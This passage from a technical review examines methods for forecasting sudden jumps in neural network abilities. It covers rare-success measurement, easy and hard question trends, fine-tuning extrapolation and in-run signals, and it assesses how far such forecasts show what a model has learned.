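They also took the head that most suppressed the repeated name in each finished model and moved its weights into the early checkpoint. This recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement the model made by the end of training. The head's late development is thus a plausible reason for the late recovery, though blocking the head throughout training would test this more directly.

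Training the same model with different seeds could provide evidence without any intervention. Because the same ability emerges at very different steps in different Pythia runs, researchers could check whether the attention pattern always arrives with it. If it does, a cause tied to a fixed step, such as the learning-rate schedule, can't explain why the two appear together. They may not always do so, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of syntactic attention and the models' abilities across BERT runs with different seeds. Runs that never acquire the ability, like those in the lower of the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, are especially informative, because if the attention pattern forms in one of them, something else must be preventing the ability from emerging.

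## Forecasts made before the jump

Another way to test an explanation of a jump is to use it to predict one that hasn't happened yet. Researchers who know what a network is acquiring, and what is holding it back, should be able to say roughly when it will succeed. They should be able to do this even for the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent in 2022, which by their account could not have been predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

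Most reported early signs of a jump come from looking back over saved checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. Researchers who do this already know when the jump happened. If they try enough quantities, some will have changed shortly before it by chance. If they examine only runs that jumped, they also can't tell how often the same sign appears in runs that never jump. In a forecast, researchers fix the signal, the predicted time of the jump and the acceptable error before they see the outcome.

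Some studies fit a method to weak models and check it against stronger ones that already exist. This backtest is stricter than a search for precursors but weaker than a forecast made in advance, because researchers can try several formulas and keep the one that best matches the stronger models' results.

### Counting very rare successes

A small model that scores zero may still succeed once in many thousands of attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a question until it has succeeded *r* times, where *r* is usually 1 or 2, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If it takes *K* attempts to reach *r* successes, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. With *r* = 1, a model that first succeeds on attempt 4,000 has an estimated success rate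 of 0.025 percent.

With *r* = 1 the estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success raises it a lot. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the estimate averages about 0.7 percent with *r* = 1 and about 0.2 percent with *r* = 2. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this bias, which inflates the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues used nearly the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues had for exact-match accuracy:

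success rate ≈ exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ)

where *N* is the number of weights and *c* and *a* are constants. If *a* is 0.5, making a model four times as large changes its success rate to the square root of the old one. Four models, each four times as large as the one before, could then succeed 0.01, 1, 10 and 32 percent of the time. A test with one attempt at each of 100 questions would show almost nothing for the first two, but PassUntil can measure both and so predict the others.

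Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion weights. Before training the largest model, they predicted its score on a set of programming problems, and its actual score differed from the prediction by 0.05 percent. A match that close was probably partly luck, because one or two successes per question give a noisy estimate.

On some other tasks, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and suggest that several circuits for the same task may cause it. The formula would then predict too low a score for the larger model, which is worse than predicting too high a score if the ability is dangerous.

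The method also works only where guessing scores zero. On a four-option question, lucky guesses would hide a small improvement.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Multiple-choice tests therefore need another approach. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. However, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) points out that most earlier methods fitted their curves partly to models whose performance had already jumped.

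Wu and Lo tested 56 language models and sorted the questions by how much probability the models below the jump gave to the correct option. As training computation increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out, keeping the overall score flat. The score began to climb at about the point where performance on easy questions stopped falling.

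One of the hard MMLU questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18 percent, and the option that would be correct without the "doesn't" 29 percent. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. A question counts as easy if small models favoured the right option for whatever reason, and performance on it will then seem to fall in models without that bias. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would show how much of the pattern remains.

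Wu and Lo forecast the jump by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only results from models below the threshold. They extended both curves, averaged them and converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and a set of Persian questions, their forecast followed the later rise better than a standard S-curve did.

But they located the threshold by eye on the full accuracy curve, so the jump itself determined which models they used to predict it. They also chose the degrees of the two polynomials, 5 and 2, after seeing the pattern. On MMLU, the curve for easy questions was too high and the one for hard questions too low, so averaging them reduced the error. The method is a promising backtest, but someone who had only the weaker models would not know how close the jump was.

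### Fine-tuning small models to locate the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when a model will beat chance on a task, using only models that don't. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They could therefore observe the jump in small models fine-tuned on various amounts of data, and extrapolate to predict when it would appear in models given only a few examples in the prompt.

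For each amount of data, they described the jump as a flat line with a corner:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *E* the loss at which the score begins to rise, *A* the slope and *B* the score before the rise. Like Du and colleagues, they used loss instead of size. The corner moves with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

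where *k*, *a* and *C* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose *a* is 1 and the corner is at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 examples and 2.0 with 500. For a prompt with five examples, the formula then puts it at about 1.78. This is a long extrapolation, so Snell and colleagues gave more weight to the smallest datasets, often a few hundred examples, and calculated a range of plausible values as well as a best guess.

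They fitted the formula to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true corner, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. All four tasks met this standard when they used all the small checkpoints. They then left out the later ones to see how early the method would have worked:

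| Task | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The lead is measured by comparing the first model past the jump with the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast. This is a generous estimate because, on GSM8K, a forecast from a later checkpoint just missed the standard, though the next one succeeded again.

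A margin of 0.1 nats can also cover a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its largest version, which has 70 billion weights. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If a 0.15-nat drop can take nearly five times as many weights, then on the tasks with a twofold lead, a guess that the jump would come right after the strongest available model might also have landed within 0.1 nats. Comparing the formula with that guess would show how much the formula adds. The APPS forecast is untested because no LLaMA 2 of that size exists.

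A comparison of two model series is more convincing. The second version of OpenLLaMA differed from the first only in its training text. The method correctly predicted, from the small checkpoints alone, that the second version's MMLU score would start to rise earlier. A developer choosing between two sets of training text could use such a prediction even if it were somewhat wrong about exactly when each score would start to rise.

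These forecasts are still made only a short way ahead of the jump. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of its computation, but on abilities the smaller models already showed.

### Signals within a single run

Progress measures changed long before the jump in modular addition and sparse parity, which made them candidates for an early warning. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* tested two kinds on a simpler task, in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. In four runs that grokked, the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did, while the plateaus in the paper's main runs on this task lasted at least 5,000 epochs. Measures like those Barak and colleagues used gave no useful warning either. The distance the weights had moved levelled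 off early, and the pattern for the correct rule barely appeared in the last hidden layer until the jump.

The paper reports another signal, the network's response to changes in weight decay. The researchers restarted training from many points on the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early on the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. From about 4,000 epochs before the jump, larger increases made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later.

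This helps describe the network's state during the plateau, but nobody could use it as a warning in its present form, because researchers must keep training until the jump happens to find out how much a change in weight decay has shifted it. The researchers also analysed only runs that ended in a sharp rise (30 of the 105 that qualified, out of 1,000), so the results on this task don't show whether the same ordering appears in networks that never generalize.

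Researchers can guard against some of these problems by fixing their criteria beforehand. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) chose the stretch of training to examine before sampling any of the runs it reports. In every new run of a one-hidden-layer network that learned addition modulo 31, the features kept changing during that stretch while the training loss was nearly flat. Choosing the stretch in advance prevents researchers from picking one that suits their results, but it doesn't predict when a particular run will jump. The delay law of Truong, Truong and colleagues roughly predicts that time.

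*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) proposes that induction heads in language models form at about 1.24 times the training step at which previous-token heads form. The median error was 5 percent on six models left out of the fit, but five of them were close variants of the Pythia models used for fitting, and all the checkpoints were already public. In a control test, predictions based on 200 randomly chosen heads had an error of 42.5 percent, against 8.7 percent for previous-token heads. But related models may form induction heads at similar steps anyway, and Dong doesn't test whether the rule predicts better than assuming that they always do. The result is too weak to overturn the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that timing varies randomly between seeds.

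Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour are retrospective. They make the same criticism of the local learning coefficient, which nobody has yet used to predict a transition before it occurred. As an example of forecasting in advance, they cite Biderman and colleagues (2023), who tried to predict which training passages a large model would memorize, using smaller models or an early part of the large model's own run. Biderman and colleagues argued that missing a memorized passage is worse than a false alarm, because the developer then pays for a full model that leaks the passage, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. An early warning of a dangerous ability would involve a similar trade-off, so a study of one should report both misses and false alarms.

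### Whether a correct forecast shows acquisition

A forecast can succeed without the forecaster knowing what the network is learning. The PassUntil formula, for example, contains only model size and two fitted constants. If small and large models lie on the same smooth curve, that is some evidence that nothing special happened at the size where the ordinary score jumped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the average can also be smooth when different questions become solvable at different sizes. Hu and colleagues can partly check for this because they also fit a separate curve to each question.

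Snell and colleagues say they don't know why their method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. Either would move the jump to weaker models, so the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even a formula derived from theory may fit several mechanisms. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates the length of the plateau in a simple model of grokking. In that model, changes in the starting weights, signal strength, weight decay or amount of data can produce similar curves for different reasons. Someone could therefore predict a plateau's length correctly from its early part and still be wrong about its cause.

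A failed forecast does not show that the model acquired nothing. In the Pythia models, an ability could depend on a recognizable attention pattern and still appear at a step that nobody could have predicted from the model's size. A forecaster would then have to estimate the probability that the ability appears in each stretch of training and check those estimates against many runs.

A forecast is most useful for attributing a jump to a proposed mechanism when it follows from that mechanism and a simple extrapolation would miss it. Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking met both conditions. In language models, researchers could use an attention pattern to predict which of a set of new runs will acquire an ability within the next few thousand steps, then compare these predictions with ones based only on the training step and the loss. If the attention pattern predicted better, it would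 contain information about that ability and not just about the model's general progress. Showing that the pattern causes the jump would still require an intervention.
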